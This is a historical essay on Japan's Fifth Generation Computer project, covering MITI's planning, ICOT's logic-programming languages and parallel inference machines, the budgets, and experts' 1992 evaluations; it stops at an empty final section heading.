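# Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Project and the Record of State-Directed Technology Races

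## Japan's computer industry and the decision of 1982

The Fifth Generation Computer Systems project was a national research programme that Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) ran from 1982 to 1993. It aimed to build a new kind of computer, in which many processors would work at the same time to draw logical conclusions from stored facts. Governments in the United States and Europe set up their own computing programmes in the same years. The episode bears on whether state planning produces a lasting race or an effort that stalls, and on how a planned programme's results compare with those of a more commercial industry, in this case the American one.

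### The computer makers and the ministry

Around 1980 Japan's six main makers of computers and computer equipment were Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Toshiba, Mitsubishi Electric and Oki, though not all of them still built large general-purpose machines. Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's planners, later wrote that Japanese computing had by then caught up with the latest foreign work. Kahaner (1993) reported his judgement to American readers in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*.

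The basic designs, though, were largely American. Hitachi and Fujitsu had decided to make their machines compatible with those of IBM, the dominant American manufacturer, so that they could run programs written for IBM computers (Cusumano 1989, *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology*). NEC kept an incompatible design inherited from another American firm, Honeywell. Compatibility gave a Japanese maker's customers a large stock of ready software, but it also meant that IBM, in effect, decided what the maker's next machine had to be able to do.

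MITI owned none of these companies. It influenced them by bringing company engineers, professors and officials together in committees to agree on a technical goal, and then by paying for research towards it on condition that rival firms did the work jointly. Philip Treleaven, a British computer scientist who lectured at the project's first conference, admired this procedure. His *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* describes it as gathering the leading experts in Japan, collecting what the best people elsewhere knew, building a consensus, and handing the plan to Japanese industry. He thought the plan was the most valuable part of the project.

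The ministry's record with joint research was mixed. Its hardware projects, including one on chip manufacture in the late 1970s, had raised the companies' skills. Most of its software projects had failed, including one that Cusumano describes in detail. In 1966 MITI set up a joint venture of Hitachi, Fujitsu and NEC to write a common programming language for the three firms' incompatible machines. The venture had 200 engineers and a subsidy of 2 billion yen. The technical problem was too hard for the time, and the members lost interest because two of them had adopted IBM's design as their standard. MITI ended the subsidy and dissolved the venture in 1972.

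A later project shows how conditions attached to funding could backfire. From 1976, 17 firms had 7.5 billion yen over five years to create an automated "software factory". After two years with almost no progress, the directors let each firm build tools for its own needs, as long as they all used a common base, such as a shared programming language. The shared language was PL/I, which had seemed neutral between the established languages, but few programmers ever adopted it. The firms finished about 20 tools, mostly for a way of working that was already becoming outdated. A project on recognising patterns such as printed characters, which began in 1971 and had about 22 billion yen, did better. Toshiba and Fujitsu built on its results in machines that read addresses for the post office, and the Fifth Generation drew directly on some of the experience.

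### Planning, 1979–1981

In the mid-1970s MITI asked the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC) to look into a computer that would break with existing theory. JIPDEC was a non-profit body that government and industry had set up in 1967, and it paid for its reports partly from the profits of bicycle racing. In 1979 JIPDEC formed a committee under Tohru Moto-oka, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tokyo. By Furukawa's count, well over a hundred meetings followed before the end of 1981, with about as many participants.

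JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) lists the members of the study's committees. MITI's electronics policy division organised the study. The main committee had 22 members, including a banker, a shipbuilder and someone from each of the six computer makers. A task group of ten worked under it. Five of them came from the Electrotechnical Laboratory, MITI's own research institute, and none came from the six makers. So the companies that would have to build the machines took part in forming the consensus, but they seem to have had less say in its technical core.

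Kazuhiro Fuchi, who headed information sciences at the Electrotechnical Laboratory, was the laboratory's most important figure. He chaired the subcommittee on basic theory and went on to direct the project. The planners had considered five directions: inference machines, large databases, powerful workstations, networks of specialised computers, and supercomputers for scientific calculation. They put inference at the centre, along with logic programming. In *The direction the FGCS Project will take*, Fuchi (1983) presented logic as the key to both handling knowledge and designing parallel machines.

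An ordinary program is a list of steps that the computer carries out in order. A logic program, in a language such as Prolog, is a set of facts and rules. Given the facts that Hana is Ken's mother and Ken is Yuki's father, and a rule defining a grandmother, the computer can infer that Hana is Yuki's grandmother. Each application of a rule is one logical inference. Many inferences in a large problem do not depend on one another, so the planners expected that many processors could share the work. They bet that logic programming would serve both as the language of artificial intelligence and as a way to keep a parallel computer busy.

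Supercomputing went to a separate MITI project, which began in January 1982 and aimed at 10 billion arithmetic operations a second. Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, complains that much of the foreign press confused the two projects. This matters for any claim about foreign reactions because a supercomputer, unlike an inference machine, competed with products that American firms were already selling.

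### The announcement of October 1981

The planners presented their proposals at an international conference in Tokyo from 19 to 22 October 1981. The minister spoke, and researchers from the United States, Britain, France and West Germany lectured and sat on panels.

The central target was a speed of 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS). The committee reckoned that one inference took a conventional computer between 100 and 1,000 instructions, and that existing machines managed 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS. The goal was therefore at least a thousandfold increase, and at the far end of both ranges a hundred-thousandfold one. The applications were just as specific:

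- translation between several languages with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, 90 per cent accurate before human editing, at no more than 30 per cent of the cost of human translators
- answers to questions in professional fields, using at least 5,000 words and 10,000 rules
- a typewriter that takes dictation with a vocabulary of 10,000 words
- a store of about 100,000 pictures that the computer could interpret and search

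The work was to take ten years: three for basic technology, four for subsystems and three for a complete prototype.

The participants were polite, but several had doubts. In the panel transcript that JIPDEC (1982) published, I. Toda of the public telephone corporation NTT warned that it is extremely difficult to design a general-purpose machine in a field where nobody has much experience. He advised starting with systems for particular uses, and expected that turning the results into products would take more than ten times the effort of the basic research. Jacques-Louis Lions, who headed the French computing institute INRIA, thought that the planners had not consulted users enough. A speaker from IBM's research division called the project high-risk and said that the people from Hitachi and Fujitsu had sounded more conservative than the planners. In closing, Moto-oka conceded that a lack of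 resources kept the project from covering applications more broadly.

MITI did not yet have the money either. S. Okamatsu, its director of electronics policy, told the conference that the ministry had 15 million yen for studies that year, had asked for about 500 million for the next, and wanted some 10 billion for the first three years. He was arguing with the Ministry of Finance about it "day after day". (The project eventually cost about 54 billion yen over 11 years, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum.)

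### The name and the aims

The computer industry grouped computers into generations by their components: vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits, then chips with very large numbers of circuits. By that count the fourth generation was just arriving, and MITI used "fifth" to signal that it meant to go past it. But Gaines points out that IBM had in practice defined the early generations by bringing out new families of machines, and that some people doubted there had been a fourth. Norbert Szyperski, the head of a West German computing research centre, told the Tokyo conference that the name was "a very good marketing idea", close enough to the familiar third generation and open enough to cover almost anything.

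The aims went well beyond computing. The committee expected the new machines to raise productivity in farming, distribution, offices and public services, where it had lagged behind manufacturing. It also expected them to save energy in a country with almost no oil and to help care for an ageing population. These hopes were set out in a planning document, and nobody had costed them.

The planners also wanted to improve Japan's standing abroad. Foreign critics accused the country of living off other people's research and adding none of its own, and the planners partly agreed. Okamatsu described earlier policy as developing technologies after other countries had announced them, and called the new project "a complete departure from the past". The committee wrote in JIPDEC's report that its purpose was neither to follow nor to imitate, and that Japan, now an economic power, had a duty to invest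 in leading fields. MITI had gained most of its experience with catch-up goals, which involve copying or improving a technology that already works. It was now applying the same methods to a frontier goal, one that nobody had yet shown to be reachable.

It is less clear how far the planners meant to compete. Donahue's *The Next Generation Computer* describes the project as an attempt to overtake the American computer industry. The committee's own words give this some support. Japan was to take a world lead and gain "bargaining power", and the work was to remain a national project whose course Japan could decide for itself. But the same people invited foreign researchers to join, promised to publish, and limited state support to basic research. Lions asked in Tokyo whether a partner country would get all of the results and what would happen once the work came close to products, but he got no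 clear answer in the discussion. Foreign officials could read the plans as a threat or as an offer of cooperation, depending on what they were looking for.

### Why MITI set up ICOT

The planners asked for a central body to run the project, rather than handing the work out to companies and hoping that the parts would fit together. This body would be neutral between government, industry and universities. It would draw up plans, do the fundamental research itself, contract the rest out to manufacturers and laboratories, and judge the results. Government, firms and universities would lend it staff, and a small core group would stay for the full ten years. The arrangement looks like a remedy for the software projects of the 1970s, in which the joint organisation built nothing and only passed money to its members, though none of the planners described it that way.

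As a result, MITI and the companies founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo in 1982 by joint investment, with Fuchi as director. The companies' main contribution was people, and the institute started with about 40 researchers seconded from them. MITI paid the whole research budget each year, according to Kahaner's summary of Furukawa's account.

### Race pressure and three tests

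Garvey (2020), in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, argues that the 1981 announcement set off a global arms race in artificial intelligence that ran for more than a decade. This combines several claims, and some could be true even if others are false.

Race pressure is the push on one actor to spend more, move faster or accept more risk because of what a rival does, or because of what the actor believes the rival is doing. Belief is enough. A government can feel race pressure from a project that is going nowhere, if its advisers think otherwise. Three tests help to separate the pressure from its results:

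1. Did rivals change their budgets or timetables because of the programme? Alarmed speeches do not settle this. A minister who cites Japan in order to win money for a plan already on the desk has shown only that Japan made a useful argument. Better evidence would be a sum or a date that moved after October 1981, with papers showing that Japan was the reason.
2. Did the effort on each side last? A programme stalls when it loses its funding, its goals or its users before it reaches the result that justified it. A programme can keep its budget for ten years and still stall in this sense, if it quietly gives up its original goals.
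3. Did it yield technology that people used? That means people outside the programme, who had a choice. Prototypes, papers and trained researchers are worth something, but they do not pass this test.

A project may easily do well on one test and badly on another. Japan's project could have frightened other governments into spending without producing anything that anyone bought.

### From state direction to the market

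"State-directed" and "commercially driven" are two ends of a scale. In a fully state-directed programme, a government chooses the technical goal and the timetable and pays for most of the work. In commercially driven development, expected sales mainly determine the direction and the funding, even where public money paid for earlier research. Most cases lie between the two, and some move along the scale over time. The software-factory project began with central designs and shifted towards the market when its directors let the firms build what they needed.

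The Fifth Generation project was largely directed by the state. A ministry set the goal and the ten-year schedule and paid for the research, but private companies supplied the researchers and could use what they learned. By contrast, TRON, a Japanese effort to design an open family of computers, began in 1984 without government sponsorship. Its founder, Ken Sakamura of the University of Tokyo, had sat on the Fifth Generation task group. According to Cusumano, scores of firms had joined TRON by 1988, including all the major Japanese manufacturers.

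Japan was also a democracy, where MITI had to argue for its money every year and companies could decline to join its projects, as the large manufacturers apparently did with a software project in 1973. The planners warned against letting rulers use computers as a tool for governing people. The Japanese case is therefore evidence about state planning that works through private firms, and it bears only indirectly on authoritarian rule. A government that can order companies to take part, and need not defend its budget in public, might hold a programme together for longer or might keep a bad one going, but MITI's actions in 1982 are not evidence for either.

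## What the project built and what it cost

The project's speed target, set in logical inferences per second (LIPS), means little until one knows how much work an inference is. It is not much. The family in the earlier example fits into four lines of Prolog:

```
parent(hana, ken).
parent(ken, yuki).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
?- grandparent(hana, Who).
```

The first two lines are facts. The third is a rule: X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y who is a parent of Z. The last line is a query for a grandchild of Hana. Words that begin with a capital letter are blanks for the computer to fill in.

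The computer works backwards from the query. It first matches the query to the left side of the rule, which counts as one inference and leaves two conditions: Hana must be somebody's parent, and that person must also be a parent. The second inference matches the first condition to the first fact, which identifies that person as Ken. The third finds Ken's child, Yuki, in the second fact. A machine that runs at 30,000 LIPS, as ICOT's first computer did, could answer this query 10,000 times a second. At 100 million LIPS (100 MLIPS), the lower end of the target, it could do so 33 million times a second.

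Some inferences in real programs have to match long, nested structures and others hardly anything, so a LIPS figure should be given with the program used to measure it. A common choice is a two-line program that joins two lists, which takes one inference for each item in the first list and one more to finish. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, 2022) uses the same program to test whether a system counts as Prolog. ICOT also quoted the speeds of its parallel machines for this operation. Its inferences are easy, so a working expert system would have run more slowly than those speeds suggest.

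### Why logic

The 1981 plan included approaches other than logic. Among its 27 or so projects, Gaines lists work on machines for Lisp, the language of most American research in artificial intelligence. The plan also included data flow machines, in which each operation runs as soon as its inputs arrive, and improved versions of the ordinary computer. Fuchi's group placed logic above all of these. In Furukawa's account, which Kahaner reproduces, a logic programming language was to be the interface between hardware and software. Engineers would design processors to run that language fast, and programmers would use it to write everything from the operating system to the expert systems.

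The idea was attractive because a database table is already a set of facts, and rules of grammar or medical diagnosis fit fairly naturally into if-then form.

In an interview quoted in Gaines's *Sixth Generation Computing*, Fuchi said that people had searched for the basic operation of thinking for more than 2,000 years, and that logic was "just the one that mankind found". He called it the only solution at present, but he did not claim that it captures how people think, and he wanted more research on what goes on in the brain.

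Prolog was largely untried. According to Furukawa, nobody had done systematic research based on it before the project, so ICOT had to start by developing a workstation for that research. Gaines pointed out two weaknesses in the language at the time. The order in which a programmer wrote the rules could decide whether the program found its answer, and Prolog did not distinguish a false statement from one that the computer had merely failed to prove. ICOT could tolerate both weaknesses, but parallelism was a more serious problem, and changing the language meant changing the whole project because everything depended on it.

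### From Prolog to KL1

A Prolog system works through its possibilities one at a time. Suppose Hana has two children, Ken and Mari, and only Mari has a child. To find a grandchild of Hana, the system tries Ken, finds no child, then goes back and tries Mari. This backtracking is much of what makes Prolog convenient, because the programmer states what counts as an answer and the system does the searching.

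Backtracking is harder to manage with many processors. The two conditions in the grandparent rule share the blank Y. If one processor looks for Hana's children while another looks for anybody who is a parent, they may fill in different names for Y and have to reconcile them. If the first processor fills in Ken and later takes the name back, every processor that has used it must undo its work too. *Parallelism in Logic Programming* (Ueda, 1989) compared two ways to handle this. A system can keep ordinary logic programs and exploit whatever parallelism they contain, or it can offer a different language in which programmers describe processes and the communication between them.

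ICOT chose a different language. Its researchers studied Keith Clark and Steve Gregory's Relational Language and Ehud Shapiro's Concurrent Prolog, and ICOT's Kazunori Ueda then designed a simpler language, guarded Horn clauses (GHC). A Horn clause is a rule like the one above, with a single conclusion and any number of conditions. GHC adds a test, called the guard, before the main conditions. When several rules could apply, the computer can check all their guards at once. As soon as one rule passes, the computer commits to it and permanently discards the others. The conditions after the guard can then run in parallel as separate small processes.

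These processes communicate through shared blanks. Any process that needs a value waits until another process fills it in. The computer never reverses a choice, so a value stays once it has been filled in, and no processor has to signal the others to restart. This keeps the overhead low on a large machine.

This design meant giving up automatic search. In the case of Hana's two children, a GHC program can commit to Ken, find that Ken has no child, and fail, even though Mari's child would have been a valid answer. To cover both possibilities, a programmer has to write the search into the program, for example by putting the children in a list and starting a process for each. Ueda later acknowledged in *Concurrent Logic/Constraint Programming* that many people thought such languages had rather little to do with the rest of logic programming.

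KL1, the kernel language of the parallel machines, has GHC at its core. In Kahaner's report, Furukawa calls the invention of GHC the most important achievement for the project's success, because it let ICOT divide the research into hardware built for KL1 and software written in it. That is a good argument for GHC's value in organising the work, but its benefit to artificial intelligence is harder to see. The planners had chosen logic partly so that the machine would do the reasoning, but programmers using KL1 had to do much of that work themselves.

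ICOT's researchers wrote search programs in KL1 to recover some of the inference that the planners had wanted in the hardware. The most successful was MGTP, a theorem prover, or program that looks for proofs of logical statements. Uchida (1994) suggests in *General Report of the FGCS Folow-on Project* that a theorem prover can serve as a "higher-level inference engine" for other applications, and ICOT's legal reasoning system used MGTP this way.

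### The machines

The main product of the first stage was the Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI), a single-processor workstation. Nishikawa, Yokota and colleagues describe it in *The Personal Sequential Inference Machine (PSI)* as a workbench for producing the project's software. Mitsubishi built the first one, and by Gaines's account it began operating in December 1983 at about 30,000 LIPS, with room for up to 80 megabytes of main memory. By the planners' own estimate of existing computers, the PSI was no faster at inference than machines already in use, and it fell short of the 100,000 LIPS that the plan had set for even its slowest logic machine. But it gave ICOT its own workstation, with an operating system that ICOT wrote entirely in an extended Prolog. The second version's processor needed only three circuit boards, down from more than ten in the first.

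ICOT had scheduled a first parallel machine, based on data flow techniques, for late 1984. It used a more conservative design for parallel work in the second stage. Multi-PSI was a network of PSI processors, and only the network controller had to be developed from scratch, according to *Parallel Inference System*, ICOT's description of the hardware for its 1992 demonstrations. Reusing the PSI processors was sensible because it let programmers start on parallel software well before the final machines existed.

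ICOT's researchers wrote the operating system, PIMOS, in KL1, and by 1992 they had used it in their own research for more than four years. Operating systems usually manage a computer's resources centrally, which creates a bottleneck when there are hundreds of processors, so PIMOS divided the work among a hierarchy of managers. *OS for Parallel Inference Machines*, the catalogue entry for ICOT's later free release of the system, puts the source code at 5.5 megabytes and reports that resource management caused no bottleneck with 256 processors.

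For the last stage ICOT developed five different Parallel Inference Machines (PIMs), in order to compare designs. *Outline of 5 modules of PIM* gives their maximum sizes:

- PIM/p had 512 processors in clusters of eight, with a shared memory in each cluster.
- PIM/m had 256 processors in a grid and kept strict compatibility with Multi-PSI.
- PIM/c had 256 processors, also in clusters of eight, but with a different network between the clusters.
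- PIM/k and PIM/i had 16 processors each and served for experiments on the design of a single cluster.

The plan called for a prototype with 1,000 processors, but no single model came near that. Uchida writes of PIMs with about 1,000 processors, but that number seems to fit only the five models' combined total of 1,056.

*Parallel Inference System* gives a speed of 300,000 to 600,000 reductions a second for one processor of PIM/p or PIM/m when it joins lists. A reduction is the KL1 counterpart of an inference. For a full PIM/p, the paper gives about 250 million reductions a second. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, Tärnlund, a Swedish specialist in logic programming whom ICOT had invited to assess the results, put the performance of a PIM at about 100 million logical inferences a second (100 MLIPS) and judged that the project had "more than reached" its target.

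The two totals are closer than they look. The 250 million figure is close to the speed of one processor multiplied by 512, so it is the maximum for a machine with every processor always busy. Furukawa's forecast of later machines implies about 200,000 LIPS for a PIM processor, or roughly 100 million LIPS for 512 of them. By either figure, the machines reached the bottom of the target range but stayed well below the top. Furukawa thought a machine in a large cabinet might reach 1 billion LIPS by about 2000.

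Tärnlund added that these "may not quite be the original LIPS", and ICOT's figures support that caution. ICOT equated its 250 million reductions a second with 3.6 billion instructions a second, or about 14 instructions per reduction. The planners had assumed at least 100 per inference. Special instructions for KL1 account for some of the difference, and the rest presumably comes from the easy benchmark and from a language that never backtracks. If the planners meant the more demanding kind of inference, the LIPS figures overstate how close the machines came to the goal.

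There is better evidence on how well the processors worked together. ICOT reported that MGTP ran 220 times faster on 256 processors than on one, which is 86 per cent of the ideal. Theorem proving is hard for parallel computers because nobody can predict which lines of reasoning will be long, so the program has to share out the work as it runs. However, the comparison is with a single PIM processor, not with the best theorem prover on a fast conventional computer. *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines* (Kumon and Hatazawa, 1994) describes automatic sharing of work among processors in the same cluster, but programmers generally had to arrange the sharing between clusters themselves.

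### Money and staff

Kahaner and Uchida report what MITI spent at each stage.

| Stage | Fiscal years | Budget, billion yen | Average per year, billion yen | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–84 | about 8 | 2.7 | PSI and basic technology |
| Intermediate | 1985–88 | about 22 | 5.5 | Multi-PSI, KL1, PIMOS |
| Final | 1989–91 | about 21 | 7.0 | PIMs and their applications |
| Extra year | 1992 | 3.6 | 3.6 | evaluation and improvement |
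| Follow-on project | 1993–94 | 2.6 | 1.3 | KL1 on ordinary computers |

The programme kept its funding until it was finished. The first stage received less than the roughly 10 billion yen MITI had hoped for in 1981, but annual funding then grew, reaching 7.2 billion yen in fiscal 1991, and fell only after the main work was over. Halfway through the final stage, ICOT and MITI reconsidered the schedule and added an eleventh year at half the previous year's budget.

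*R&D History of the FGCS Project*, a short account by ICOT, explains that the detailed plan for each stage came at the end of the stage before, and that the research budget depended on what the researchers had achieved. The government could therefore have cut the project back when a stage ended. Instead, the average annual budget doubled after the first stage and rose by about a quarter after the second. Officials may have been pleased with the results, but the plan already called for some growth because machines with hundreds of processors cost more to build than workstations.

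Planning in stages allowed ICOT to correct its course, as it did when it replaced Prolog with KL1. This became harder as more work depended on earlier choices. Multi-PSI used the PSI's processors, PIM/m adopted Multi-PSI's architecture, and all five PIMs ran KL1. If ICOT had decided in 1989 that logic was the wrong basis, it would have had to discard the language, the operating system and most of the software. By then, reviewers could improve the project or stop it, but could hardly redirect it.

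*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the total as 54.15 billion yen, or 416.54 million dollars, converted at 130 yen to the dollar. That rate suits the last years of the project. In the early 1980s a dollar cost around 240 yen, so the first stage's 8 billion yen was worth about 33 million dollars at the time, compared with 62 million at the later rate.

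Press reports nevertheless put the project's cost at a billion dollars or more. A billion dollars would be 130 billion yen at Ishikawa's exchange rate, about 76 billion more than the 54 billion MITI spent. MITI's figure excludes the companies' own spending, so the total was probably higher. But to make up the difference, the companies would have had to spend about 7 billion yen a year for eleven years, as much as MITI spent in its peak year.

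The staff numbers make that unlikely. According to Uchida, ICOT had 90 members in fiscal 1991, and another 500 people worked on the project at contracted companies. MITI's 7.2 billion yen comes to about 12 million yen, or 94,000 dollars, per person, which would have covered salaries and left something for equipment. Some of the larger press figures may come from early forecasts that added expected company money to MITI's. Others may have included MITI's separate supercomputer project.

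Michard (1992), reviewing the final conference for a European journal, wrote that ICOT had grown from about 40 researchers to about 200, including some foreign visitors. The later number is more than double Uchida's figure and probably includes people whom Uchida listed under the companies. The companies lent their researchers for a limited time and wanted them back. By the final stage many had stayed four or five years, longer than usual, which made it harder to keep a team together after the main project ended.

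### What became of the first promises

Besides its targets for translation, question answering, dictation and pictures, the plan called for a system that could recognise several hundred people by their voices and a program that could play the board game Go at the level of a first-grade amateur. Gaines reviewed these targets in 1984 and found several of them "not very demanding". An American expert system for configuring computers already had some 2,500 rules, and the Japanese wanted 10,000. By 1976, speech projects funded by the US defence research agency had met their goal of a 1,000-word vocabulary with less than 10 per cent error. Gaines was too optimistic, since going from 1,000 words to 10,000 takes more than adding words, but his review shows that an informed observer did not consider the targets impossible.

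Two years later Gaines had changed his view of the project. He wrote in *Sixth Generation Computing* that ICOT had concentrated on machine architecture and was doing no direct research on artificial intelligence or human-computer interaction. The emphasis had certainly shifted to the machines, but his description goes too far for the project as a whole. Kahaner's report mentions DUALS, a system for understanding natural language, and theoretical work on learning rules from examples and reasoning from hypotheses.

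Machine translation is a good example of the shift. In 1981 the project aimed to build a working translation system. By 1987 ICOT was offering to help other people build one. Fuchi (1987), in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*, told a conference of translation researchers that the project was proposing basic technologies for advanced future systems, including translation systems.

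*International Conference on Fifth Generation Computer Systems 1992 Demonstrations* (1992) lists the language, the operating system and the PIMs first, then two systems for diagnosing faults, one of them for industrial plants, and then several programs for designing electronic circuits. Furukawa's list of the project's parallel applications includes circuit design, theorem proving, genetic information, natural language and legal reasoning, but not speech or pictures. The number of topics had not shrunk, since Uchida counts more than 50 research themes in the final stage, about 20 of them parallel applications. But the topics had changed, and most of them suited a machine that was good at logic and at searching many possibilities at once.

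Of the project's original goals, expert reasoning fared best. HELIC-II, the legal reasoning system, tried to predict all the judgments a court might reach from the facts of a case. One part applied rules from the penal code, with MGTP as its engine, and another looked for similar past cases. ICOT later extended the system to simulate an argument between prosecution and defence. Uchida considered it very successful, but also wrote that the ultimate goal of this research was "still very far away". The planners of 1981 had wanted new machines in order to run such applications, but by 1992 the applications were a way to test the machines. Uchida explains that ICOT developed HELIC-II to evaluate KL1, PIMOS and its other tools.

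The project partly stalled, in that it kept its money and reached the lower end of its speed target but dropped most of the uses that had justified both. Wolfgang Bibel, a German researcher in artificial intelligence, argued that ICOT had given nothing up, because the public had mistaken a vision of knowledge engineering for the project's final targets (Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*). Gaines had said something similar in 1984, when he called the applications test cases that would push the underlying technology to its limits. Furukawa's retrospective summary of the goals fits this view, since it lists the hardware, the software and a prototype of a certain speed, but no applications. However, the plan gave the translator an accuracy and a price, which suggests that it was a target, and the planners had justified the project by the social benefits of such systems.

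### Free software and the end of ICOT

In June 1992 ICOT held a closed workshop in Tokyo for foreign and Japanese evaluators. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) lists a talk by Toshinori Saeki, a MITI official, on distributing the project's software free of charge. That August ICOT put 77 programs, including PIMOS, into the public domain and let anybody copy them over the internet. But many of the large programs were written in KL1 and would not run without a PIM, which hardly anybody outside the project had.

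MITI therefore paid for a two-year follow-on project, which began in April 1993 with 40 people at ICOT and 50 from companies. Its main product was KLIC, a program that translates KL1 into C, which practically every workstation can run. Uchida reports that KLIC reached 2 MLIPS on a Sun workstation and 3.7 MLIPS on one from Digital Equipment Corporation. If the measure is comparable, a single ordinary processor from Digital now ran KL1 six to twelve times as fast as a PIM processor. The parallel version of KLIC was less impressive at first. It used a standard message-passing package, and Kumon and Hatazawa found that its distributed performance depended entirely on that package.

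Uchida counts about 12,000 files copied to 2,200 sites in 45 countries by late 1994, with 40 per cent of the transfers going to Japan and 30 per cent to the United States. Because the files were free, these counts are weak evidence that anybody used them. Uchida also says that dozens of universities taught parallel languages with KLIC, which is better evidence of use, though only in classrooms. By then ICOT was aiming mainly at universities, because a committee set up by MITI had concluded that computer companies could not turn the results into products within a few years. ICOT arranged 15 small projects with Japanese professors and other projects with the universities of Bristol and Oregon.

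Uchida writes that the other purpose of these two years was a "soft landing" for the project. About 30 researchers moved to major universities between fiscal 1991 and 1993, many with doctorates earned through their work on the project. Fuchi went to the University of Tokyo, Furukawa to Keio and Ueda to Waseda. ICOT closed in March 1995, and several universities took the inference machines.

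## How experts judged the results

In a report dated 4 June 1992, Wolfgang Bibel judged the Fifth Generation project an outstanding success. A New York Times story from Tokyo with the same date, which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, described the project as "fizzling to a close". The two hardly disagreed about the facts. Bibel conceded that the economic effect so far was probably close to zero, and the newspaper conceded that the project had trained hundreds of engineers.

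Bibel explained such differences by describing four ways to judge a project. An accountant would work out what share of the 1981 plan's targets ICOT had met. A journalist would compare the results with what the public had expected, and an economist would look for economic effects. A scientist would ask how the world differed from one in which the project had never taken place. Bibel chose the scientist's question, which is the most sensible of the four and the hardest to answer, since nobody can observe a world without the project.

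Dividing the results into technical targets, scientific influence, trained people and commercial use makes the evaluations easier to compare. The project did well on its technical targets, though with a large qualification, and badly on commercial use. The evidence on scientific influence and trained people is favourable but comes mostly from the project's supporters.

### The workshop of June 1992

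Most of the detailed evaluations come from a closed workshop that ICOT held at a Tokyo hotel on 3 June 1992, during the project's final conference. ICOT's guide to the event names 21 participants from abroad. Ten of them each had ten minutes to present an evaluation and five more for questions. A session with MITI officials followed. Fuchi, who had directed the research under review, chaired the meeting. ICOT said the meeting was meant to collect opinions and to thank foreign scientists who had cooperated with the project and encouraged it.

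The evaluators were mostly collaborators, and many of them admitted it. Bibel had known Fuchi since 1979, and in 1990 had urged the planners to do more on theorem proving. He accepted that readers might think him biased. In his evaluation, Keith Clark of Imperial College London declared a vested interest as one of the originators of the kind of language ICOT had adopted. Hervé Gallaire had led ECRC, a laboratory similar in spirit to ICOT and shared by the computer makers Bull, ICL and Siemens. He wrote in *Report on FGCS Project* that he hoped this had not distorted his comments. Mark Stickel, an American specialist in theorem proving, wrote in *Report on ICOT* (1992) that he had spent nine months at ICOT and written code that went into some versions of MGTP, its theorem prover.

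Alain Michard of the French institute INRIA was an exception. In *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project* (1992) he described the workshop as his first direct contact with ICOT's researchers. But he worked in a different field, so he concentrated on how to exploit the results and left judging the science largely to others. Most of the people who knew enough to judge the research had taken part in it or in very similar work.

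Ehud Shapiro, whose language Concurrent Prolog was one of the models for ICOT's own, gave the bluntest description of the evening. Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, compared it to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the MITI officials in the room. Members of what he called the "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another to praise the project and ask MITI to keep ICOT going. As far as he knew, they had not coordinated, and he wondered whether such uniform opinions might simply be right. They may also have agreed because of who was invited. People asking a ministry to extend a project had good reason to play down its faults, so the faults they did mention deserve more weight than their praise.

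### Technical targets

Nobody at the workshop seems to have disputed that ICOT had reached its main target of 100 million logical inferences per second. David Warren of the University of Bristol called this remarkable. In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* he recalled that the best Prolog systems ran at about 40,000 per second when MITI announced the project, which makes the improvement about 2,500-fold. He added that an inference in KL1, ICOT's parallel language, did slightly less work than one in Prolog.

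Seif Haridi and Siwert Sundström of the Swedish Institute of Computer Science (SICS) went further, writing in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project* that ICOT had delivered nearly everything it promised, and on time. This is fair for the machines, the language and the operating system, but hard to reconcile with the translator, the dictation machine and the picture store in the 1981 plan. Bibel wrote that ICOT had met its core targets and dropped some less central topics for good reasons.

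Stickel reported that MGTP had solved open problems in mathematics, which very few theorem provers had done by then. One of these took three hours on a Parallel Inference Machine (PIM) with 256 processors. A single processor of the same power would have needed about a month, which would have limited researchers to a few attempts. But the version of MGTP that made the best use of the hardware suited only certain kinds of problem, and Stickel called it a niche theorem prover.

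Shapiro thought ICOT had not shown that logic was a better basis for computing than the alternatives. He and other believers had hoped that ten years would put the superiority of logic programming beyond doubt, but the applications had shown only that it was practical. He put this down partly to the schedule, which left little time for applications because the hardware and basic software had to come first. He thought the artificial setting mattered more. ICOT's researchers had written the applications to try out their own tools, whereas he believed that people who need an application should develop it where they need it.

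Warren said ICOT still had to show that a program ran better than one written by other methods with comparable effort, not just that it ran faster on many processors than on one. Gallaire suggested a deliberately mundane test, in which ICOT would write a payroll package and compare it with an ordinary one on speed, running costs, and the time needed to develop, maintain and adapt it. Two days later Bibel wrote that the project had proved that logic speeds up software production "by orders of magnitude". His evidence was the amount of parallel software ICOT had produced in about two and a half years, including an operating system of some 133,000 lines. Without a comparison like Gallaire's, even that much code proves little about the method.

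The evaluators disagreed about the hardware. In *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States wrote that special-purpose hardware gave knowledge-based systems no performance advantage over general-purpose hardware. Stickel thought it still gave an advantage to programs in KL1, but that mass-market processors would catch up. Bibel expected specialised machines to win in the end. Warren suspected commercial parallel computers could come close to the PIMs' performance if somebody moved ICOT's software to them. ICOT's later results with KLIC on ordinary workstations support Stevens and Warren, at least for single processors.

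Warren's main technical objection was to KL1. Programmers had to spell out how the work divided into parallel parts, which he considered too great a burden for the complex applications the project was meant to serve. He also complained that KL1 had no built-in search for solutions, which made it too primitive for most users, and that it was still not close enough to the machine to be the system's lowest layer. His own group at Bristol was developing a rival, Andorra-I, that found much of the parallelism automatically, so he had a stake in the comparison. Gallaire was more cautious and wrote that it was too early to know whether such systems would work on really large problems.

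### Ten years on one course

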